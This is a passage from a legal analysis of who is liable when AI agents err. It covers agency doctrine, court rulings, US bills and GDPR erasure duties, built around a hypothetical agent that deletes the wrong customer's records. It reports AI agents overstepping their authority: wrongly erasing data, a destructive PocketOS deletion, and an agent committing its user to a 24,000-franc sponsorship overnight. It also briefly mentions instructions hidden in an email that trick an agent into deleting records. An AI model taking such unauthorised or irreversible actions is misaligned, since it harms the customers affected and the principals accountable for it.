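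Agency doctrine would also do little to help a company whose AI agent wrongly erased records. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the usual remedy is to deny the act legal effect, so an unauthorised contract does not bind the principal. Denying a deletion legal effect would not bring the records back. That leaves the question of who compensates the person harmed, which electronic-agent statutes do not address.

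### Tool or agent: the academic debate

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that AI agents are not "mere tools", because they plan and act with little supervision. Kolt therefore analyses delegation to them using the common law of agency and the economics of principal-agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when one party relies on another whose knowledge and aims may differ. The Anna Clarke case illustrates the main difficulties that these two fields reveal with AI agents.

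The first difficulty is that an AI agent may have information its principal lacks. The approving employee, for example, couldn't know that the agent had found two customers. The second is discretion, because an instruction such as "resolve the customer's complaint" leaves open how much the agent may pay or delete. The third is loyalty, because an AI agent may pursue whatever its design rewards instead of putting the principal's interests first, as a human agent must. The customer-support agent in IMDA's example, for instance, grants refunds to settle complaints quickly.

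Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents. Principals control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them and punishing misconduct. An AI agent has no salary to lose, its decisions can be hard to interpret, and it may act too fast for anyone to supervise. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot usefully intervene. The PocketOS deletion was that fast, though it proved reversible. Kolt concludes that AI agents require new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

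Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, agree that agency law is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but oppose applying it directly. They see AI agents as fundamentally software and think it makes little sense to manage software through incentives and penalties. They would use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" for engineers to implement.

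Desai and Riedl's main instrument is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of calls through which one program uses another. An API can enforce a limit that a human agent might ignore. If the payment API had rejected any refund without a matching return, the Bristol customer would have received nothing, whatever the model produced. They add value alignment, which means training models to behave as people want, and explanations that help users prevent or reverse an agent's actions. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to the human agent's duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they propose building these duties into alignment.

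The disagreement is partly about how much existing safeguards can do. Desai and Riedl expect current technical and legal governance, with steady improvements in alignment, to be enough. In the PocketOS incident, an API accepted a destructive call without confirmation, which suggests that existing safeguards fell short, but also that a better API would have prevented the loss. Good engineering reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't settle who pays for those that remain.

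Other critics worry about what the word "agent" implies. UNCITRAL avoided the term "decision" in the relevant article of its Model Law so as not to suggest that automated systems have a will of their own. Desai and Riedl argue that applying the law of human agents to software helps people who want to claim that it is, or will become, conscious. A practical objection is that if an AI agent were a legal agent, its deployer could argue that it had exceeded its authority, a defence not available to someone who has merely used a tool.

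Supporters of the analogy see that as an advantage. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose 2011 book Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject, argued that agency doctrine divides the risk of error more fairly than a rule that binds the user to everything a program does. Under agency doctrine, a user would not have to honour an offer too absurd for a reasonable customer to trust. Article 8 of the Model Law now reaches much the same result without calling the program an agent, which weakens the case for the analogy in contract law.

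The analogy is more useful in tort, where it could close the gap in vicarious liability. Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an algorithm as a company's employee when the company controls it and benefits from it. A court could then ask whether a clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless, and hold the retailer liable if so. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar result without treating the AI as an employee. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and would judge the people and companies responsible for them by objective standards of conduct. These are proposals, and a claimant today can't assume that a court will accept them.

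Other proposals would make individual AI agents identifiable. Kolt quotes Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of abandoned agents to space junk, which keeps circling after everyone has forgotten who launched it. Alan Chan and colleagues have suggested giving agents identifiers and logging their activity, so that others can trace an action to whoever is behind it. The retailer hardly needs this for its own agent, because its logs already record what happened. These measures would be more useful if an AI agent claiming to represent Anna Clarke had sent the erasure request, since the retailer would then need to know which Anna Clarke the agent was acting for.

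Holding the AI agent itself accountable would be a much larger step. It would need legal personhood, a possibility Lawrence Solum examined in 1992, and money of its own. Otherwise the Bristol customer would have a claim against an entity that could not pay her, and the retailer would have shifted its liability to its software. Compulsory insurance could solve that, but the retailer or the vendor would presumably pay the premiums. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as one agent, because the same model may be handling thousands of conversations for the retailer at once, and an update may replace it overnight.

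### The mistaken refund

The retailer in the example is English, and England has no equivalent of UETA. A court would most likely treat the AI agent as the retailer's tool and the refund to Bristol as the retailer's own payment. The employee who approved the refund is also the retailer's agent, and approving refunds is her job, so her click is the retailer's act even if one ignores the software.

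Her click would matter more in an American state. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without human review, and she did review this refund, even though she could see little. The retailer could therefore argue that no electronic agent was involved, but this would not help it, because section 9 attributes the acts of both employees and programs to the employer.

The approval does not make the retailer vicariously liable in negligence, though. The employee was probably not careless, since the names matched, and the AI agent cannot be careless. Anyone suing in negligence would have to fault the retailer's own choices, such as accepting an approval screen that showed no address or order number.

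If article 8 of the Model Law applied, the Bristol customer could hardly claim to have relied on the refund. She had returned nothing, so she should have known that the retailer didn't mean to pay her. The retailer would have more trouble showing that it could not reasonably have expected the action, which is the other condition. Confusing two customers with the same name is a foreseeable error for a system that searches by name. A court might instead ask whether the retailer could have expected this particular payment, and the guide doesn't settle which question is right. Even if the retailer failed under article 8, it could still try to recover the money as a mistaken payment, because the article leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

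The Leeds customer doesn't have to prove whose act sent the money to Bristol, because her claim rests on the refund that the retailer has failed to pay her.

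## The defence that the AI did it: court rulings and new statutes

If an AI agent is legally a tool, a company that blames it for a mistake is blaming its own equipment. A court that accepted this defence could leave the Bristol customer with no one to sue. The defence still has some appeal, because nobody at the retailer chose the customer's number and nobody could have predicted that the model would produce it. Judges have dealt with this defence, or a similar one, in disputes over a chatbot, a search engine, a cryptocurrency exchange, a hiring platform and a web browser.

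### What the system said

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page where the airline correctly stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

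Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) misattributes to the airline. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and he saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

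Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline's own carelessness was therefore still part of the case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show what would happen to a company that could prove it had tested its system thoroughly.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The case is well known, but it has little authority as precedent because the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind any court.

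In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court similarly held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google argued that users can check the sources and generally know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected this defence and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google's system composes the summaries as new text, whereas ordinary search results point to what other people have written. Schneier gives no sum for damages and writes as though a higher court might still overturn the ruling, which came from a court of first instance.

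Google's defence would be even weaker for an agent that acts. A reader can check a summary before relying on it, but the Bristol customer could not check anything before the retailer's agent erased her records.

Schneier also objects that letting companies disown their AI's mistakes but not their employees' would give them a reason to replace employees with AI even where the AI did the job worse.

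### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and these are hard to apply when only software was involved in the transaction. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with very few orders. B2C2's program then used a fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin per ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing other customers' positions, bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth somewhat under $4 million.

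Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that makes a contract void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. Because programs had made the trades, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the emergency price as a precaution and hadn't expected anyone to pay it by mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. The court left the damages to be assessed later.

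One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed a court to undo trades that any human trader would immediately have recognised as errors. The majority's view is final in Singapore, where the Court of Appeal is the highest court. Courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to.

The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. B2C2's program always did what its code specified, and the trial judge left open whether the law should treat less predictable AI differently. Nobody programs an AI agent with the particular customer number or price it will later produce, so a court could ask only what the developer and the retailer knew about the kinds of error it makes.

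*Quoine* also shows that undoing a machine's act can itself be a breach. If the retailer's agent sells a table too cheaply and a manager notices the next morning, the retailer can't assume it may cancel the sale.

### When another company supplies the software

Derek Mobley, the claimant in *Mobley v. Workday*, is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes and before anyone at the employer had opened his file (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under three federal discrimination statutes, arguing that Workday was the employers' agent.

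Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for Northern California, allowed that theory to go forward in July 2024. See and Tyman's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) describes the ruling as possibly expanding the liability of AI vendors and the employers that use their tools. Lin reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The "agent" here is Workday, a company that can consent, owe duties and pay damages, so the ruling does not make software an agent and is consistent with the *Restatement*.

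In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim. Chang says the case involves about 1.1 billion processed applications. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California. She dismissed other parts of the complaint. These rulings decide only which claims may proceed, so the court has not found that Workday discriminated, and Workday owes no damages.

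*Mobley* may not apply to the vendor of the retailer's customer-service agent, because American discrimination statutes expressly extend the word "employer" to an employer's agents. A law that requires a seller to refund faulty goods may not extend "seller" in the same way, and then only the seller owes the refund.

The AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity* worked for the customer, as an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on a user's instructions. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to navigate, while only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon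 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California statute.

In March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court relied on the principle that a platform can refuse access to a third party even if the platform's user consents. The injunction also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stayed the injunction during the appeal, and Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report that it never took effect. Without the stay, Perplexity might have had to destroy data that it could not recover after its later victory.

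The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges took that to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether a user's permission can authorise an AI company to enter a site whose owner objects. They added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

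Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

The tool reasoning helped Perplexity because someone else was using the tool. A retailer that runs a customer-service agent is the user, so the same reasoning would attribute the agent's actions to the retailer. If a customer's own AI assistant pressed "delete my account" on the wrong account, the deletion would be attributed to the customer. But the judges limited their holding to access under the CFAA, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying they had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In a comment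 on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor if it does too much for its users, and that nobody yet knows how much is too much. Ropes & Gray likewise expects that an agent that contacts other systems directly from its developer's servers may be treated differently. Vendors host many customer-service agents this way.

### How few rulings concern an irreversible act

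| Case | Court | Statement or act | Could the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Small-claims tribunal | Statement about refunds | Yes, by paying |
| Munich ruling | First instance | Statements in search summaries | It could correct the text, but not what people had already read |
| *Quoine* | Highest court | Automated trades | Yes, and it did |
| *Mobley* | Trial court | Rejection of job applicants | Only until someone else has the job |
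| *Perplexity* | Appeals court | Browsing and shopping | Mostly, by returning the goods |

None of these five rulings decides who pays when an AI agent does something irreversible, let alone when the law required the act. *Mobley* comes nearest, since a rejected applicant usually can't get a job that has gone to someone else, but that case has so far produced no decision on whether anyone did wrong. The Ninth Circuit observed in August 2026 that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

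Disputes can also end before they reach a court. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A court would have had to decide whether his instruction to arrange access authorised the agent to buy it.

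Rulings on statements don't apply straightforwardly to acts. A false statement harms only someone who relies on it, so the court has to ask whether that reliance was reasonable. An act such as an erasure causes harm whether or not anyone relied on anything, which makes the claimant's case easier on that point. But English negligence law generally doesn't allow claims for purely financial loss. Careless advice is one of the established exceptions, because the adviser has taken on responsibility towards the person advised. A trader whose account a company closes by mistake would have to persuade the court that the company had taken on a similar responsibility towards her.

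### California bars the defence

California has gone further than the courts and banned the defence by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants that developed, modified or used AI alleged to have caused harm. According to Baker McKenzie, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute still allows other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If the Bristol customer lived in California, the retailer could contest causation by trying to show that she would have sold few lamps in those two weeks even with her account open. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen that closing a shopper's account would cost her a month's income, although a marketplace operator would struggle to argue this. Comparative fault divides responsibility between the parties, so the retailer might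 say that she ignored an email asking her to confirm the closure, or that the agent vendor's search function was partly to blame.

A retailer that is barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own may argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which relies on much the same facts. The outcome then depends on how specifically the court describes the event. Anyone could foresee that an agent searching by name would sooner or later confuse two customers with the same name, even though nobody could foresee that the model would produce this customer's number on this day.

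Yao discusses scholars who favour the general description, under which AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not divide fault between a user and a developer who could both foresee errors in general. The general description seems better for a retailer that has let an agent search by name alone. Courts normally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. If they required more for AI, AB 316 would have very little effect.

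The statute also creates no liability of its own. A claimant in California still needs a cause of action, such as negligence, and must prove each of its elements.

### When careful use still causes harm

Negligence law compensates people only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether this framework is adequate if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose the retailer tests its agent, adds a second identity check and brings the error rate for its 100,000 yearly requests down to 0.1%. The agent would still make about 100 mistakes a year. If the retailer had done everything a reasonable company would do, the people harmed by those mistakes would get nothing under negligence law.

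Human error is statistical in the same way, since careful firms also employ people who make mistakes, but vicarious liability covers a clerk's careless mistake and not an AI agent's error. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes closing this gap by giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that a court could find an agent's behaviour unlawful and make the company behind it pay. The alternative, which the paper considers worse, is to pretend that the agent is a person and ask what a human in its place would have done, which may hide important differences between people and AI systems.

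Yao would adapt existing doctrines instead. Where a user directs each step, ordinary product law applies. Where the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, a court would ask who controlled the means, as it does with independent contractors. Where the agent departs from what the user authorised, Yao would use strict product liability and the rule on "frolic and detour", which limits an employer's liability when an employee departs from their work. The agent's log would be the main evidence of where it departed from its instructions.

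Yao's scheme works well for Heyneman's sponsorship but less well for the two Anna Clarkes. The retailer's agent did its assigned job for the wrong person, so the log would show an error but no departure from the task. The frolic rule also tends to excuse the employer, so applying it to AI agents could bring back the argument that AB 316 bans, unless the developer became liable instead of the deployer.

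The gap exists only where a claim depends on fault, so it most affects people who have neither a contract nor a statutory right, such as a gallery that had planned to buy lamps through the closed account.

### Federal policy: lawsuits before rules

This gap matters more in the United States now that the White House has said it prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm.

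Bessent's principle would make developers pay, whereas the tool reasoning in *Perplexity* suggests that the user is liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, therefore expects the policy to cause disputes over who pays. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent might act in ways the law would punish in a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His concern applies best to hacking, because the CFAA requires intent, and when an agent acts on its own, there may be no person who intended the act.

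Several proposals in Congress would change this, and they differ in whom they would make liable:

- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.
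- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released in October 2026, is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, according to Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- **The AI LEAD Act**, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has separate sections on developers and deployers. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it. Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could all sue.
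- **The AI AGENT Act**, S. 5051, concerns how agents identify themselves and prove a user's consent. Certification would create a presumption that a company had complied. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's errors among the questions the bill leaves open.

The Hawley–Murphy bill has had the most attention, partly because Hawley used a Senate hearing on 30 September to call for new AI regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes that position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill would do little for either Anna Clarke, because the retailer's agent had permission to use the customer database and so its mistake was not hacking. Under the AI LEAD Act, a retailer that used its vendor's agent as intended would apparently not be liable as a deployer, and the Bristol customer would have to sue the developer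 or rely on other law. The CLAIM Act comes closest to closing the gap in negligence law, because it would remove the need to prove carelessness, though only in claims against developers.

A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026 would also expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. But it would override state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Depending on the final wording, Congress could give claimants new rights against developers while removing California's ban on the autonomy defence.

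## Wrong erasure under the GDPR

A person whose data an AI agent wrongly erases is in a much stronger position than someone who has to sue in negligence. Under the GDPR she can claim directly against the controller, which is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. Courts have also ruled several times on when a controller may blame someone else for a mistake, though not yet in a case where an AI agent made the mistake.

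The retailer and both customers are in England, so the applicable law is the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. The articles discussed here have the same numbers and largely the same text in both versions. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, but they may take them into account. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), still cites them.

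### The steps of an erasure

The controller first has to know who is requesting erasure. Article 12(6) lets it ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the person's identity. Two Anna Clarkes in the search results would justify such doubts, so the agent could have asked for an order number before erasing either record.

The company then needs a ground for erasing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) sets out the six grounds in Article 17(1).

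| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose | The address of a customer who last ordered ten years ago |
| The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal ground | A customer leaves a mailing list |
| The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing | A customer objects to an advertising profile |
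| The company processed the data unlawfully | It bought a list of stolen email addresses |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A statute sets a date for deleting copies of passports |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | A twelve-year-old's account on a games site |

A ground for erasure often covers only some of a person's data. A customer who leaves a mailing list withdraws her consent to marketing, but the shop never relied on that consent to keep her order history. An agent that erases everything whenever a ground is valid will therefore erase too much.

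Under the five exceptions in Article 17(3), the company may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. For a retailer, the exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims matter most, and they may cover only part of a customer's record.

Next, the company has to find the data. AEPD points out that an agent's memory and logs may contain personal data, so a customer's data may remain there after the agent deletes her from the database. The company must design the memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them.

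The company must erase the data "without undue delay" and, under Article 12(3), tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within that first month and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

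Article 19 requires the company to notify everyone to whom it has disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. After a wrong erasure, this duty can cause further data loss. If the retailer's agent automatically notifies the delivery company and the marketplace's payment provider, they may delete the copies the retailer could have used to rebuild the Bristol customer's record.

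### Restriction as a reversible first step

Article 18 provides a milder measure, called restriction of processing. The company keeps the data but stops using them, except with the person's consent or for a few purposes such as legal claims. A person can demand restriction in four situations:

- while the company checks her complaint that the data are inaccurate;
- when the processing is unlawful but she prefers restriction to erasure;
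- when the company no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim;
- while the company considers her objection to the processing.

The EDPB also suggests restricting data when a controller needs time to decide whether to grant an erasure request. If the agent had restricted the Bristol customer's data, an employee could have lifted the restriction as soon as she complained. She would still have lost sales in the meantime, because the marketplace could not have processed her orders, but she would have kept her proofs of purchase.

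Restricting data doesn't extend the one-month limit. The retailer still has to decide within that time, and it can't leave data restricted indefinitely to avoid wrongly erasing it.

### Why a wrong erasure is a data breach

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), includes "accidental or unlawful destruction". Erasure is also a form of processing, so it needs a lawful basis. The retailer has a basis for erasing the Leeds customer's data because she requested it, but it has no basis for erasing the Bristol customer's.

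Article 5(1)(f) makes protecting personal data against accidental loss and destruction a basic principle of the GDPR. Article 32 requires technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too.

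The definition requires "a breach of security". The retailer could argue that there was none because its agent used valid credentials and had permission to erase data, but the ICO's guidance makes this argument hard to maintain. Under the guidance, security includes ensuring that people authorised to delete data act only within their authority, and that the organisation can recover data lost by accident. An agent permitted to erase the records of customers who ask for erasure exceeds its authority when it erases the records of a customer who did not ask.

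### Birthlink

The ICO applied these rules to paper files that the charity Birthlink destroyed. Birthlink has run the Adoption Contact Register for Scotland, which helps adopted people and their birth relatives find each other, since 1984. After a match, the charity kept the file as a "linked record". According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice Birthlink* (2025), some of these files held photographs or handwritten letters from birth parents, and Birthlink said that some contained the only record of who an adopted child's father was.

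In early 2021 the charity wanted more space in its filing cabinets. The managers recorded that they saw no barrier to destroying most of the linked records. Someone they had consulted later recalled telling them to destroy only what they could replace, and to list the types of paper in the files first. Nobody checked the files in this way. In April staff took out the files and bagged them for shredding. One person said they were uncomfortable about shredding photographs and cards, but was told that "it needed to be done".

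Birthlink kept no list of what it destroyed. It later estimated that it had destroyed 4,800 files (24 drawers of about 200 each), and described the number of relatives who appeared in them as "incalculable". It now believes that fewer than 10% of the files contained irreplaceable items. The ICO gave this figure limited weight, because nobody can tell whether the surviving files that Birthlink sampled resemble the ones it shredded.

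Birthlink reported the breach in September 2023, two years and five months late, after an inspection by Scotland's Care Inspectorate. The charity said its people had not recognised the destruction as a data breach. The ICO replied that a controller can't use its own lack of procedures as an excuse for not noticing a breach. It also rejected the argument that the risk was moderate because nobody had come back in four years and found a keepsake missing. Birthlink had told very few people about the destruction, so few had any reason to check.

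At the time, Birthlink had no policy on keeping or destroying data, no adequate approval process and no data protection training. The ICO found that these measures would have cost very little and would probably have prevented the loss. It classed the infringements as negligent because the managers destroyed the files deliberately but without intending to break the law.

The ICO calculated the penalty from the legal maximum of £17.5 million. It took 70% of this for seriousness and 0.3% of the result for the charity's small size:

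£17,500,000 × 0.70 × 0.003 = £36,750

It had first proposed £45,000, when it planned to treat Birthlink's failure to inform the affected people as an aggravating factor. It dropped that factor after hearing the charity's reasons, which may explain the difference. It then cut the fine to £18,000 because a larger one could have threatened the charity's services.

The ICO based its finding on the missing policies, approvals and training, which were the responsibility of the charity as a whole, so it did not have to decide which employee had been careless. It could examine an AI agent's wrong erasure in the same way, by looking at how the retailer tested the agent and which approvals the retailer required. If the retailer has kept the agent's logs, it should at least be able to find out whose records the agent deleted.

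### Compensation and the excuse of someone else's mistake

Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers damage from an infringement to compensation from the controller or processor. The claimant must prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link between them. The controller avoids liability only by proving that it bears no responsibility at all for what caused the damage.

The CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024) limits how far a controller can blame an employee. Juris, which runs a German legal database, kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected in writing. When he sued, juris answered that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have ignored instructions. The court held that this was not enough. A controller must ensure that its employees follow its instructions, and when one of them causes a breach, the controller must prove that no failure in its own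 duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage.

A retailer could argue that *juris* leaves it free to blame an AI agent, because the agent is not an employee and the court relied partly on provisions about people who act under a controller's authority. But the court's main concern was that letting controllers blame such people would undermine the right to compensation. Letting them blame software would undermine it at least as much, since the customer can't sue the software.

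The retailer would do better to rely on *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed millions of people's data online. The CJEU held that a breach alone doesn't prove that the controller's security was inadequate. Articles 24 and 32 require a controller to reduce the risk, not to eliminate it, but the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A retailer that had tested its agent thoroughly, added a second identity check and still made a few mistakes might argue that its measures were appropriate.

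That defence suits attacks by third parties, such as the Bulgarian hackers, better than mistakes by an agent the retailer itself uses. When the agent erases the Bristol customer's data without a lawful basis, the retailer breaches Article 5 however good its security is. On a literal reading of *juris*, the retailer cannot then rely on the exemption if that breach caused her loss. That would be close to strict liability, which is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's description of Article 82 as a fault-based regime. A careful retailer could argue this, but the outcome is uncertain.

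*Natsionalna* would apply more directly if an outsider had tricked the agent into deleting her records by hiding instructions in an email. The retailer could then avoid liability by proving that no failure in its security had made the attack possible.

The CJEU also told national courts to examine what security measures do in practice, and not to treat an expert's report as always necessary or as sufficient on its own. A good benchmark score or a vendor's certificate would therefore not be conclusive. Proof may be harder for AI agents than for ordinary software because, as the AEPD notes, an agent can act differently each time it receives the same input. If the retailer can't reproduce the error, it will struggle to show that its own choices did not cause the error.

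### What counts as damage

An infringement alone is not damage, so the claimant in *juris* could not win merely by showing that the company had ignored his objection. But the harm does not have to be serious. The CJEU accepts that even a short loss of control over data can count as damage if the person proves that she suffered from it.

The CJEU's *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release on the Bulgarian case, adds that fear of misuse can count as damage. This helps victims of data theft more than victims of wrong erasure, since nobody obtains data that an agent has erased. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), the CJEU also accepted negative feelings such as annoyance, again if the claimant proves them and their cause. In August 2025, the English Court of Appeal similarly held in *Farley v Paymaster* that such claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The claimants were police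 officers whose pension statements had gone to out-of-date addresses.

Compensation covers the whole loss but doesn't punish. If the erasure cost the Bristol customer £1,200 in profits, the retailer owes her £1,200 for that loss. The number of provisions the retailer broke and how careless it was affect only the fine.

Article 82 is most useful to her for her lost sales, which are hard to recover in negligence. It expressly covers material damage, and the GDPR's recitals list financial loss as an example.

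### Who decides the means

AEPD's 2026 guidance treats an AI agent as a means of processing personal data. The controller decides the means, so the company that chooses to use the agent remains responsible. AEPD suggests classifying the other companies involved by the role each would have if no AI agent took part. A service that only supplies opening hours has no role under data protection law, while one that receives personal data to do the controller's work is a processor. If the agent vendor passes customers' messages to a model developer, the developer is normally a sub-processor.

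The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* likewise says that an AI agent's autonomy does not remove the organisation's responsibility, even if the organisation blames the agent for a mistake.

Under older EDPB guidance, only a controller may decide the essential means of processing, such as whose data to process, but it may leave technical details to a processor. An agent that picks a customer's record is choosing whose data to erase, and nobody at the retailer made that choice. The vendor designed the search, and the developer trained the model that picked from the results. Arguably, a vendor whose design settles such matters for hundreds of shops helps to determine the means and is a joint controller.

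The ICO accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control what agents do, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. That is a good reason to hold the retailer responsible, but a weaker reason to treat the vendor as only a processor, especially if the retailer can't change how the agent searches.

The CJEU has interpreted "controller" broadly. In a Lithuanian case, a public health centre had commissioned a mobile app during the Covid-19 pandemic but never completed the purchase. The court held that the centre could be a controller, even though it had processed no data itself, because it had helped to decide what the app was for and how it worked. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, calls this the court's first Grand Chamber judgment on legal responsibility for AI tools, but acknowledges that the term "artificial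 intelligence" never appears in it. However, the app did not choose its own actions, so the case doesn't settle who determines the means of processing when an AI agent chooses its actions.

The classification affects whom the Bristol customer can sue:

| Company | When it owes her compensation |
|---|---|
| Controller | Whenever its processing infringes the GDPR and harms her, unless it proves it is not in any way responsible |
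| Joint controller | On the same terms |
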